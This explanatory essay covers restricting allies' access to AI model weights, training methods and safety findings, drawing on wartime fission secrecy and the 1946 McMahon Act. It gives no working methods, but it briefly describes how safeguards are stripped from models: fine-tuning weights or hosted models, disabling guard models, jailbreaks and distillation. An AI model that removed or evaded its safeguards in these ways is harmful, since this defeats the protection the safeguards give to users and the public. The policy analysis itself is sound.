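# Restricting the sharing of AI model weights, training methods and safety findings among allies

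## What allies can share, and what a restriction can change

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Governments and firms elsewhere use those systems, test them and build on them. A developer or its government can withhold model weights, training methods or safety findings even from close partners. The usual reason is security, since each additional holder of a secret is another place it could be stolen from. But a partner who receives nothing may repeat an accident, miss a flaw it would otherwise have found, or buy from another supplier. Lowering one risk while raising another in this way is called risk shifting.

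In this debate, "ally" covers a government in a security partnership with the one imposing the restriction, and any developer based in either country. Two competing developers in the same city also count as allies, because each has to decide whether to tell the other about a flaw.

The choice between sharing and restricting became concrete in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required the American developer Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two of its models to any foreign person, allied or not (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Physicists and governments had faced the same choice over nuclear fission from 1939 onward, and some of the best evidence on the harms of secrecy comes from that case.

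### Weights, methods and findings

When deciding whether to share something with an ally, it helps to ask whether the giver can take it back, whether it would also make the recipient's models more capable, and who is at risk if the recipient never gets it.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. Once the developer shares a copy, it has almost no way to guarantee that it can take it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot roll back every copy or make users adopt a fix, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for all users at once. Sharing weights with an allied ministry is safer than putting them on the internet, but the developer must still rely on the ministry's assurance that it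 deleted the file and that nobody copied it first.

An ally that receives a model's weights also gets everything the model can do without paying to train it, and can easily remove the safety measures. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), anyone with the weights can trivially disable add-on safeguards such as guard models, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that training on a few dozen examples can remove even the safeguards trained into the model itself within minutes. An ally that never receives the weights loses mainly its independence, because it cannot run the model if the supplier cuts it off and can examine the model only on the supplier's terms.

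Training methods are the know-how for building a model: algorithms, data preparation and training procedure. Engineers who have learned them can't be made to forget them, and in one respect they are more useful than weights, because a recipient with enough computing power can apply them to future models. The giver also can't easily share only the harmless part. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that no amount of practical "how to" information is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. An ally without the methods builds weaker models or pays to rediscover what its partner already knows, which is mainly a commercial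 and strategic loss.

A safety finding is a result about how a model fails, how people can misuse it or how to make it safer. Incident reports count too. A finding is no easier to take back than a method, but this matters less because most findings add little to what the recipient's models can do. The exceptions include jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), which are as useful to attackers as to defenders, and techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably, which also make it a better product. Shevlane grants that selective disclosure works well for plain facts, so a developer can often share the fact that a model gives way under a certain sort of pressure and withhold the working exploit.

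If a country doesn't tell an ally about a flaw, the ally's users keep relying on the flawed system, and firms that build on a shared model inherit its flaws. Some of those firms may well be in the country that withheld the finding, so withholding it can harm that country too. The case for withholding therefore looks strongest for weights and weakest for safety findings, with training methods in between.

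### How governments and developers restrict sharing

A government classifies information by marking it as secret and letting only cleared people see it. Classification suits information that the government produces or pays for, but the government doesn't produce or pay for most AI research.

Private developers are more likely to run into export licensing. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation can count as a release, and so can seeing an item if that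 reveals how it works. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares AI prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian, which the law treats as an export to Canada.

BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, exempt green-card holders, naturalised citizens and protected persons such as refugees from the rule. For everyone else, a licence is necessary only if sending the same technology to the person's home country would require one. BIS's *Part 734* also excludes published information and fundamental research from the regulations. This creates a slightly strange incentive to publish, because a company may need a licence to share a finding in confidence with one foreign colleague but needs none to publish it.

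Licensing can delay safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their tests in weeks. A developer can then delay its release, restrict the testing to US citizens, or risk penalties. For certain biological technologies, BIS requires no licence for the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which coordinate controls against chemical and biological weapons. But information on militarised biological agents falls under a stricter State Department regime, where even the usual exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not apply. Bloomfield and colleagues base their argument mostly on the text of the rules. They don't count the tests that licensing delayed or narrowed, though they note that OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 of "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". They also see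 a benefit in the rules, because a developer that is liable for what its model tells foreign users has a good reason to test it carefully.

BIS put the weights of the largest models on its control list in January 2025. The rule waived the deemed-export licence for regular employees of companies headquartered in a group of favoured countries, according to the National Law Review, so its drafters had evidently noticed the problem of allied staff. BIS rescinded the control effective 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. BIS is left with a more improvised tool, the "is informed" letter, in which it tells a named company that a particular export needs a licence. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, these company-specific notices make the requirements volatile and prone to sudden reversal.

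Developers can also restrict sharing by contract. An allied firm might agree to keep the weights at one site, or to show its test results to nobody else. A contract binds only those who sign it, and it cannot recover a leaked file.

The easiest way to restrict sharing is to say nothing, which requires no law or signed agreement. It is also the hardest restriction to observe, because outsiders can't tell a developer that has nothing to report from one that is withholding its findings. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) suggested exploring a more deliberate form of restriction, in which researchers would assess the risk before publishing in sensitive areas and would share through arrangements that favour safety and security.

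### Gated access

Gated access is a middle option between sharing a model's weights and sharing nothing. Approved users query the model on its developer's servers but never receive the weights. Shevlane calls this structured access and describes it as separating software as a tool from software as information. It requires use controls, which determine who may use the model and what they may ask it to do. It also requires modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the model or building a copy without the restrictions. Because the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can monitor its use, block a user, or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-3 to approved users was an early example.

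Remote access to a model appeals to allies because they can do a good deal of testing without a copy of it. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could even run interpretability tests, which look at a model's internal workings, this way on a model that otherwise stays private.

Developers' safeguards can fail. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports a trial in which the Law Reform Institute put direct questions about military equipment to public models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, although the testers had not tried to get round the safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. Users may also be able to remove safeguards if a developer lets them fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on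 their own examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2024 demonstration in which researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights they never held.

The law on gated access is also unsettled. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how the November 2026 rule departs from that advice for AI chips. The June 2026 order raised the separate question of whether querying a hosted model counts as an export.

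### What a restriction lowers, and what it shifts

The most direct benefit of a restriction is that it leaves fewer copies to steal. Each holder has its own servers, staff and contractors, and a thief needs only one of them to make a mistake. A restriction can also slow the spread of an ability that others will eventually reach, which gives defenders longer to prepare. Finally, if a developer finds a flaw in its model, or the model finds flaws in other people's software, keeping the details secret until a repair is ready protects everyone who would otherwise be open to attack. Once the repair is in place, continued secrecy protects very little, and anyone who has not heard about the flaw has no reason to install the repair.

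However, the excluded party may build the capability itself. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank sceptical of restrictions on open models, sees the Chinese model Kimi K3 as a sign that openly available models may trail the leading proprietary ones by quarters rather than years. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, also a work of advocacy, asks whether restricting access controls a capability at all, or only who can use it easily. Both are fair challenges, but a lead of a few quarters is still useful for repairing something in the meantime, though much less so for keeping the capability from others permanently.

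If two developers share nothing with each other, both may have to discover the same failure through accidents, and people may be harmed each time. Restrictions can also remove outside checks, as when a developer drops foreign specialists from a test because their licences would arrive too late. This is a significant loss because many of the leading biosecurity experts come from Canada, Britain and the European Union, as Bloomfield and colleagues note.

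Finally, an ally may change suppliers. The Mondaq briefing describes real concern among businesses outside the United States about relying on American models that a policy change can make unavailable overnight. An article at Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push worldwide adoption toward Chinese models. That forecast concerns open models and applies less to a narrow restriction on one hosted system. If an ally does switch, the restricting country has less influence over how the ally uses AI, and both may depend on tests that neither can inspect.

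### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each organisation that holds a model's weights has a 5% chance of having them stolen in a given year. If only the developer holds them, the chance of theft is 5%. If two allies also receive copies, the chance that all three keep them safe is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%, which leaves a 14.3% chance that at least one copy is stolen.

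Suppose 20% of models have a serious flaw and the developer's own tests catch half of these. Then 10% of models have an undetected flaw. An independent outside tester who catches half of what the developer missed brings this down to 5%.

Gated access lets the outsider test the model without receiving a copy of its weights. Suppose the connection still adds one percentage point to the risk of theft, which covers both stolen logins and distillation, in which somebody copies some of a model's abilities by training a second model on its answers. Suppose too that a tester without the weights catches only 40% of the remaining flaws.

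| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of an undetected flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The developer shares nothing | 5% | 10% |
| One ally tests through gated access | 6% | 6% |
| Two allies receive the weights and one of them tests | 14.3% | 5% |

On these numbers, gated access achieves four of the five points of improvement in flaws and adds about one of the nine extra points of theft.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a theft or an undetected flaw would do. Each option's expected harm is the sum of the two events' harms, each multiplied by its probability, and the best option has the lowest total. Sharing the weights is better than sharing nothing only if an undetected flaw would do more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a theft. Gated access is better than sharing nothing if a flaw would do more than a quarter as much harm as a theft, and sharing the weights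 is better than gated access only if it would do more than eight times as much. A theft would do less harm if rivals were about to build an equivalent model anyway, because the thief would gain only a few months. That would strengthen the case for sharing.

The multiplication also assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be. An outside tester who runs the same tests as the developer will tend to miss the same flaws, and in the worst case the figure stays at 10% however many allies take part. An ally with different methods and specialists is therefore more useful than one with a larger team doing the same thing. For theft, dependence lowers the combined risk. If all three holders are vulnerable to exactly the same attacks, the chance of theft stays near 5% instead of rising to 14.3%. Unequal security is more worrying. If one ally's yearly risk rises from 5% to 15%, the combined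 risk rises from 14.3% to 23.3%, so it matters where each holder stands on a scale such as the five security levels that the research organisation RAND has set out for protecting weights.

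## Keeping nuclear fission secret, 1939–1945

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could split the nucleus of a uranium atom. This reaction, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If it also releases neutrons, these can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons. Such a chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb, depending partly on how many neutrons each fission releases.

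Over the next six years, physicists and governments repeatedly had to decide who should learn results like that one. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep them from Germany while sharing them among friendly laboratories. By early 1943 the United States was withholding them from Britain too, and the US Army from many people working on its own bomb programme, the Manhattan Project.

### Szilard's request and the French refusal

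*Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on private papers and interviews, traces the idea of an embargo to the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. British physicists disliked the secrecy and thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he proposed would not work.

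The discovery of fission made the idea of secrecy urgent. Szilard, by now in New York, approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes the letter as a plea not to publish if fission released neutrons. In Weart's summary, the letter was more tentative and promised a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later about his own uranium work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

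The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently and estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). They asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. The manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers.

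Joliot-Curie's group refused to withhold its results. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees loosely connected to Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed for work on nuclear power. They did not believe that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany. An American press release had also wrongly stated that the Washington group had already announced the French result. Szilard explained that the Washington paper concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot-Curie cabled back that he would publish.

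His group's next paper appeared on 22 April and estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Weart, the paper prompted one British and three German scientists to alert their governments, and may also have encouraged Soviet research. The embargo had depended on every capable laboratory joining, and the French had no way to check that the others would keep their word.

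### How the American journals censored themselves

French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but scientists in the neutral United States continued. The government's uranium committee let the physicists decide whether to publish. Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a few others to withhold papers. One was Louis Turner of Princeton, who had predicted that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn into a new fissionable element if it absorbed neutrons in a reactor. That element, plutonium, turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb.

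In June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Neptunium is the intermediate step between uranium and plutonium, so they had published the most essential part of Turner's prediction. Weart says they had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Britain, unlike the United States, was already at war, and a careless American paper could help Germany build a weapon to use against Britain.

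The protest helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who was already organising a review system. Weart dates his proposal to around the beginning of June, while *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb, dates it to April. Breit had the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a publications committee, and he chaired its uranium subcommittee. He then asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His reviewers passed each paper round by post. They released the harmless ones and withheld the rest, which they could still send to a limited number of researchers. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research.

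No law required any of this. In *Gregory Breit*, a telephone interview with Weart (1975), Breit recalled that he had relied on people without official clearance and had left Szilard out because of prejudice against him.

Breit's scheme resembled the one that failed in 1939, but it needed agreement from the editors of one country's journals rather than from rival laboratories in four countries. France was also collapsing, which made the danger harder to dismiss. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date, so they did not have to give up the credit. Many of the papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, came out in *Physical Review* in April 1946 (APS News, 2024).

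### Did the silence cost Germany a reactor?

Of the results kept secret, Fermi's measurement of graphite is the most likely to have mattered. Slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily. A reactor using natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce.

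In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption cross section, which is the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron, expressed as an area. They got 3.0 millibarns (3.0 × 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres), low enough to make graphite promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of the Columbia group, eventually took Szilard's side.

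In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg. They built a sphere of graphite blocks 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source in the middle and measured how the density of slow neutrons changed with distance. This gave them the diffusion length *L*, a measure of how far slow neutrons travel before the graphite absorbs them. They then calculated the absorption cross section from

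σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus. A diffusion length of 36 centimetres gave 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. After subtracting what they thought the impurities absorbed, they were left with 7.5 for carbon itself. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. Germany went on to concentrate on heavy water and never got enough of it.

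Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments in several countries, also treats Bothe's result as an error and gives the correct diffusion length as about 50 centimetres. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, blamed Bothe too, saying in 1967 that air between the blocks had spoiled the experiment.

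Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. They went back to the German reports and recalculated the measurements with modern data. Both sides had used a scattering cross section of about 4 barns, measured at Columbia in 1935, but the correct value is about 4.9 barns. This error inflated both sides' absorption figures by roughly a fifth. Fermi's absorption figure of 3.0 was close to the correct value only because of other errors in his method, and when his team repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

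| Material | Wartime absorption figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, used by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite, from purer coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT, the American reactor grade | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe); 3.0, then 4.9 (Fermi) | 3.2 |

Even after correction, the German graphite absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the American reactor grade. The cause was boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. A few months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found about seven boron atoms per million in the Siemens material. When Park and colleagues simulated graphite with Hanle's impurities, they got 7.7 millibarns, the same as Bothe's corrected result. Air gaps therefore can't have mattered much, since 1% air would have raised the figure to 17.7 millibarns.

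The German Army also knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in February 1942. It rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The Americans solved the problem with an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces and the highest wartime production priority. Germany was short of coke even for steel, and its imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940.

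Park and colleagues have the better evidence on why Germany gave up graphite, because the Army's review shows that the Army had the right explanation and still rejected graphite. Publication might have helped Germany a little, since a figure of 3.0 from Fermi would have given Bothe a reason to suspect his material a year earlier, but it would not have supplied the coke. The embargo probably achieved less than Weart suggests, at least for graphite. Withholding Turner's paper may have been more useful, although the neptunium letter revealed part of its contents within weeks.

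The secrecy may also have misled allies. Weart notes that the French scientists who escaped to Britain were committed to heavy water, and that the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Fermi's unpublished figure for carbon could have changed their approach.

Germany also suffered from its own secrecy. The Army distributed research reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's boron measurement directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with that measurement and the better scattering value he adopted in 1944, Bothe would have arrived at 5.0 millibarns for carbon, almost exactly the American figure.

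### What Flerov noticed

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, reported in *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any neutron hitting them. The discovery was important, but no American responded in print. The American physicist Herbert York later wrote that this silence helped convince the Russians that the United States had a big secret project.

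In 1942 Flerov, by then a Red Army lieutenant, came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear physics had vanished. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary biography. Others could have noticed the same thing. TIME reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

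The Wilson Center, introducing a letter from the head of the Soviet project, attributes the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943 to pressure from his scientists and to intelligence reports, so it would be too simple to say that the embargo gave him the idea. Soviet intelligence had been receiving British documents since 1941. Flerov's inference added to that evidence and required no spying, because the abrupt silence in the journals showed that results were being withheld. If the silence had been less abrupt, with harmless fission papers still appearing, it might have been harder to interpret.

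### The break with Britain

British scientists led fission research in 1940 and 1941 and told the Americans a good deal about their work. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in as little as two years. Its reports went to Lyman Briggs, chairman of the American uranium committee, who locked them in a safe. The other members did not see them until the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in August to find out why nobody had reacted. President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that October, but Churchill took until December to answer, and the two programmes stayed separate.

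A year later the Americans were well ahead. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, saw little reason to share when the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work", and officials suspected that Britain wanted the technology for its post-war industry. In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only what it could use during the war, even if withholding the rest slowed the American project. The Americans stopped sharing information on heavy water production, the electromagnetic separation of uranium, the properties of plutonium, fast-neutron reactions and bomb design.

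The restriction hurt both sides. It held up the Montreal Laboratory, where British and Canadian scientists were designing reactors. Britain retaliated by no longer sending scientists to America, which slowed work there, and the Americans then ended the exchange altogether. The British estimated that a programme of their own would need about 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel, and a uranium separation plant costing up to £50 million to build. They decided to ask the Americans again before starting one. The State Department's *List of papers* records a series of messages from Churchill to Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins, starting on 16 February 1943. By March the American science administrators had concluded that they wanted British help with bomb design and uranium separation.

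Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms of their countries' atomic cooperation at Quebec on 19 August 1943 (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). The United States and Britain each promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing information to third parties. Churchill let the American president set the terms of any post-war commercial benefit to Britain. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work.

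The agreement required "full and effective interchange" in research, but only between people "engaged in the same sections of the field", so a country with no programme in an area could claim little information about it. For the design and operation of large plants, exchange depended on ad hoc arrangements that the committee had to approve. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used this vagueness to keep information in separate compartments, and negotiators took until December to agree on detailed rules. Under a later arrangement, the Montreal team could have data from American research reactors, but not from the reactors that produced plutonium, and nothing on plutonium chemistry. Congress did not know of the agreement when it passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which ended technical cooperation.

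### Fuchs and the other spies

The Klaus Fuchs case is the strongest argument for keeping the British out of the American bomb project. Fuchs was a German refugee who had worked on the British bomb project at Birmingham, where he began passing secrets to the Soviet Union. He came to the United States with the British mission in late 1943 and moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in August 1944. He learned there how the plutonium bomb worked and gave the Soviets a detailed description. The Americans had relied on British vetting, and Fuchs would not have been at Los Alamos if they had admitted no British scientists.

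However, a rule excluding allies would not have stopped Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, two Americans who also passed information on the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos. It also would not have stopped John Cairncross, a British civil servant who gave Moscow documents on Britain's own research before the joint project existed. *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, a post on the researcher's blog Coldspur, argues that Britain long remained a richer source for Soviet intelligence than the United States. If so, the Americans had good reason to worry about British security, but withholding American secrets would not have fixed it. If they had refused to cooperate, Britain might have built its own bomb programme with Fuchs working on it.

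Excluding the British would probably have deprived the Soviets of their best source on the plutonium bomb, but not their only one. The Manhattan Project would also have lost the British mission's other members. Vetting individuals more carefully would have addressed the danger from Fuchs more directly, and could have applied to Hall and Greenglass as well.

### The hazard at Oak Ridge

Groves's compartmentalization also restricted what Americans on the Manhattan Project could share with each other. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, most of the staff did not know what the product was for. The physicist Richard Feynman described the consequences in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*. The talk is one participant's recollection after thirty years, told with some relish.

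Los Alamos sent the physicist Emilio Segrè to Oak Ridge to check how the plant was measuring its product. He saw workers moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water and asked if they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much in one place, so they had assumed it was safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which allows a much smaller amount of uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction.

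A chain reaction sustains itself when, on average, at least one neutron from each fission causes another fission. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which this happens. In a small lump of uranium metal, most neutrons escape before they cause another fission. In a water solution, they slow down as they bounce off hydrogen, which makes them far more likely to split uranium-235. Feynman put the amount needed in water at less than a tenth, and perhaps a hundredth, of the amount needed without it. Ordinary uranium in ordinary water cannot sustain a chain reaction because the water and the uranium-238 absorb too many neutrons, so handling practices that were safe at the start of the enrichment process became dangerous as the proportion of uranium-235 rose. A tank that went critical could release enough radiation to kill people nearby, though it would not explode like a bomb.

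The shape and position of the containers matter too. A long thin pipe loses more neutrons through its surface than a squat tank of the same volume, and two tanks that are safe apart can go critical side by side because neutrons from each reach the other. A single weight limit for staff can't cover every case, so a plant's engineers have to understand the reason for the limit to recognise a dangerous arrangement that nobody has listed.

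Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to explain them. On J. Robert Oppenheimer's advice, Feynman told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the hazard worked. The senior officer agreed within a few minutes. Feynman then explained to the engineers how neutrons behave, and they redesigned the plant, separating containers and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons.

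## The United States and its nuclear allies after 1946

When the war ended, British ministers expected the United States to go on sharing nuclear technology, which they regarded as a joint discovery. Congress instead made most such sharing a crime through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. President Truman signed it on 1 August of that year. Britain then built its own reactors and bomb. One of the reactors caught fire in 1957, and the United States resumed close cooperation the following year.

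### What the McMahon Act forbade

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissionable material in the United States and almost every plant that could make it. Nobody could export the material or take part, even indirectly, in producing it abroad. The Act also banned any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that there were effective international safeguards against destructive uses.

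The Act's most lasting invention was a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided it could safely publish. Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data is secret because of its subject, no matter who writes it or whether an official has seen it, so lawyers call it "born secret". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the Act continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls in peacetime.

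Anyone who passed on Restricted Data to give an advantage to "any foreign nation", including an ally, faced up to 20 years in prison under the Act. If the person also meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death. The definition of Restricted Data made no exception for safety information. A report on how to keep a plutonium-producing reactor from overheating concerned the production of fissionable material, so it was Restricted Data, like the reactor's blueprints, unless the Commission chose to release it.

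Roosevelt's wartime promises to Britain had no legal force against the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Only a treaty that the Senate had approved, or an international agreement that Congress approved after the Act, could override it. The Quebec Agreement was neither, nor was the 1944 Hyde Park memorandum, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised full collaboration after the war. The March 1946 arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union in Canada, made senators even less willing to trust British security.

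Senator McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have proposed the ban if he had known about the Quebec Agreement. This may have been politeness, since leading senators were angry when they learned in 1947 that the agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948, and in return the Americans agreed to exchange information on nine subjects, including health and safety and the basic properties of reactor materials. This provided a narrow channel for safety information, although officials on each side had to work out what they could legally share.

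### Britain's own bomb

A small committee of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. William Penney, who led the design work and had been at Los Alamos during the war, argued that a first-class power had to show it could make one. The ministers also feared that the United States might retreat into isolation and leave Britain to face an aggressor alone. The McMahon Act strengthened the case for a British bomb, since Britain could no longer count on American help.

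Wartime sharing saved Britain from an expensive mistake when it chose the material for its own bomb. *Independence and Deterrence* (1974), the official history by Margaret Gowing and Lorna Arnold, records that scientists who had stayed in Britain favoured uranium-235, while those back from America favoured plutonium. They estimated that a uranium bomb would need ten times as much fissile material to produce half the explosive power, and that a uranium separation plant would cost ten times as much as a reactor for the same number of bombs. Britain could not afford to try both, as the Americans had, and it chose plutonium.

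Britain tested its first bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after deciding to build one. It spent much of that time building the industrial plant. The first plutonium reactor at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, took about three years to build, whereas the Americans had built their first full-size reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, in about a year during the war. American drawings would have saved design work but would not have supplied the engineers, steel and money that post-war Britain lacked. On this evidence, the cut-off may have delayed the first British bomb by a year or two, although nobody can measure the delay directly.

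British teams had to work out again how to run production reactors, extract plutonium from used fuel and manufacture a bomb. Without the American method for extracting plutonium, British chemists developed their own, which used an organic solvent and was more efficient than the one Hanford had used during the war. Britain duplicated American work again on the hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in November 1952. Britain decided to build one in July 1954 and tested one successfully in November 1957.

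Britain and the Soviet Union both built atomic bombs despite the cut-off. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, three years before Britain. The cut-off did limit how much new American work could leak through Britain. In 1949 the American and British governments discussed combining their programmes, but the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, in early 1950 helped end the talks. Fuchs was by then a senior scientist in the British programme, so full exchange after 1946 would probably have put more American secrets within his reach.

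### How graphite stores energy

The two Windscale reactors, known as piles, were large blocks of graphite with horizontal channels for uranium fuel. Graphite slows neutrons, but they also damage it. A neutron that gives a carbon atom more than about 25 electronvolts knocks it out of its place in the crystal. The atom lodges between the layers of the graphite and leaves a gap behind. The damaged crystal holds more energy than an undamaged one. Physicists call the difference Wigner energy, after Eugene Wigner, who predicted the damage in 1942 while working on the Manhattan Project.

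In hot graphite, displaced atoms move about and soon drop back into gaps. In cool graphite they stay displaced, and energy accumulates that later warming can release suddenly. Each atom that returns to a gap releases 13 to 15 electronvolts, according to DoITPoMS, a materials science teaching site. That heat helps other atoms move, and they release more heat in turn.

A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. If one in a thousand is out of place and each releases 14 electronvolts, the gram releases about 110 joules, enough to heat it by roughly 100 °C. The release sustains itself if each degree of warming releases more energy than the graphite needs to warm by that degree and replace the heat lost to its surroundings.

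Windscale's operators encountered the effect when a pile's core temperature rose for no apparent reason. They responded by annealing the graphite, heating it deliberately so that it released its stored energy gradually. They reduced the cooling air, ran the pile at low power until a release began, and let it spread through the core. They had to improvise this method because the designers had not planned for it. Some pockets of graphite did not release their energy, and removing all of it became harder over the years.

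### The fire of October 1957

In October 1957 the operators began the eighth or ninth such anneal, this time on Pile 1. The first heating seemed to be fading, so they heated the pile again on 8 October, although parts of the core were still getting hotter. The instruments did not show this because their designers had placed them for the temperature pattern of normal running, and changes to the fuel had altered that pattern.

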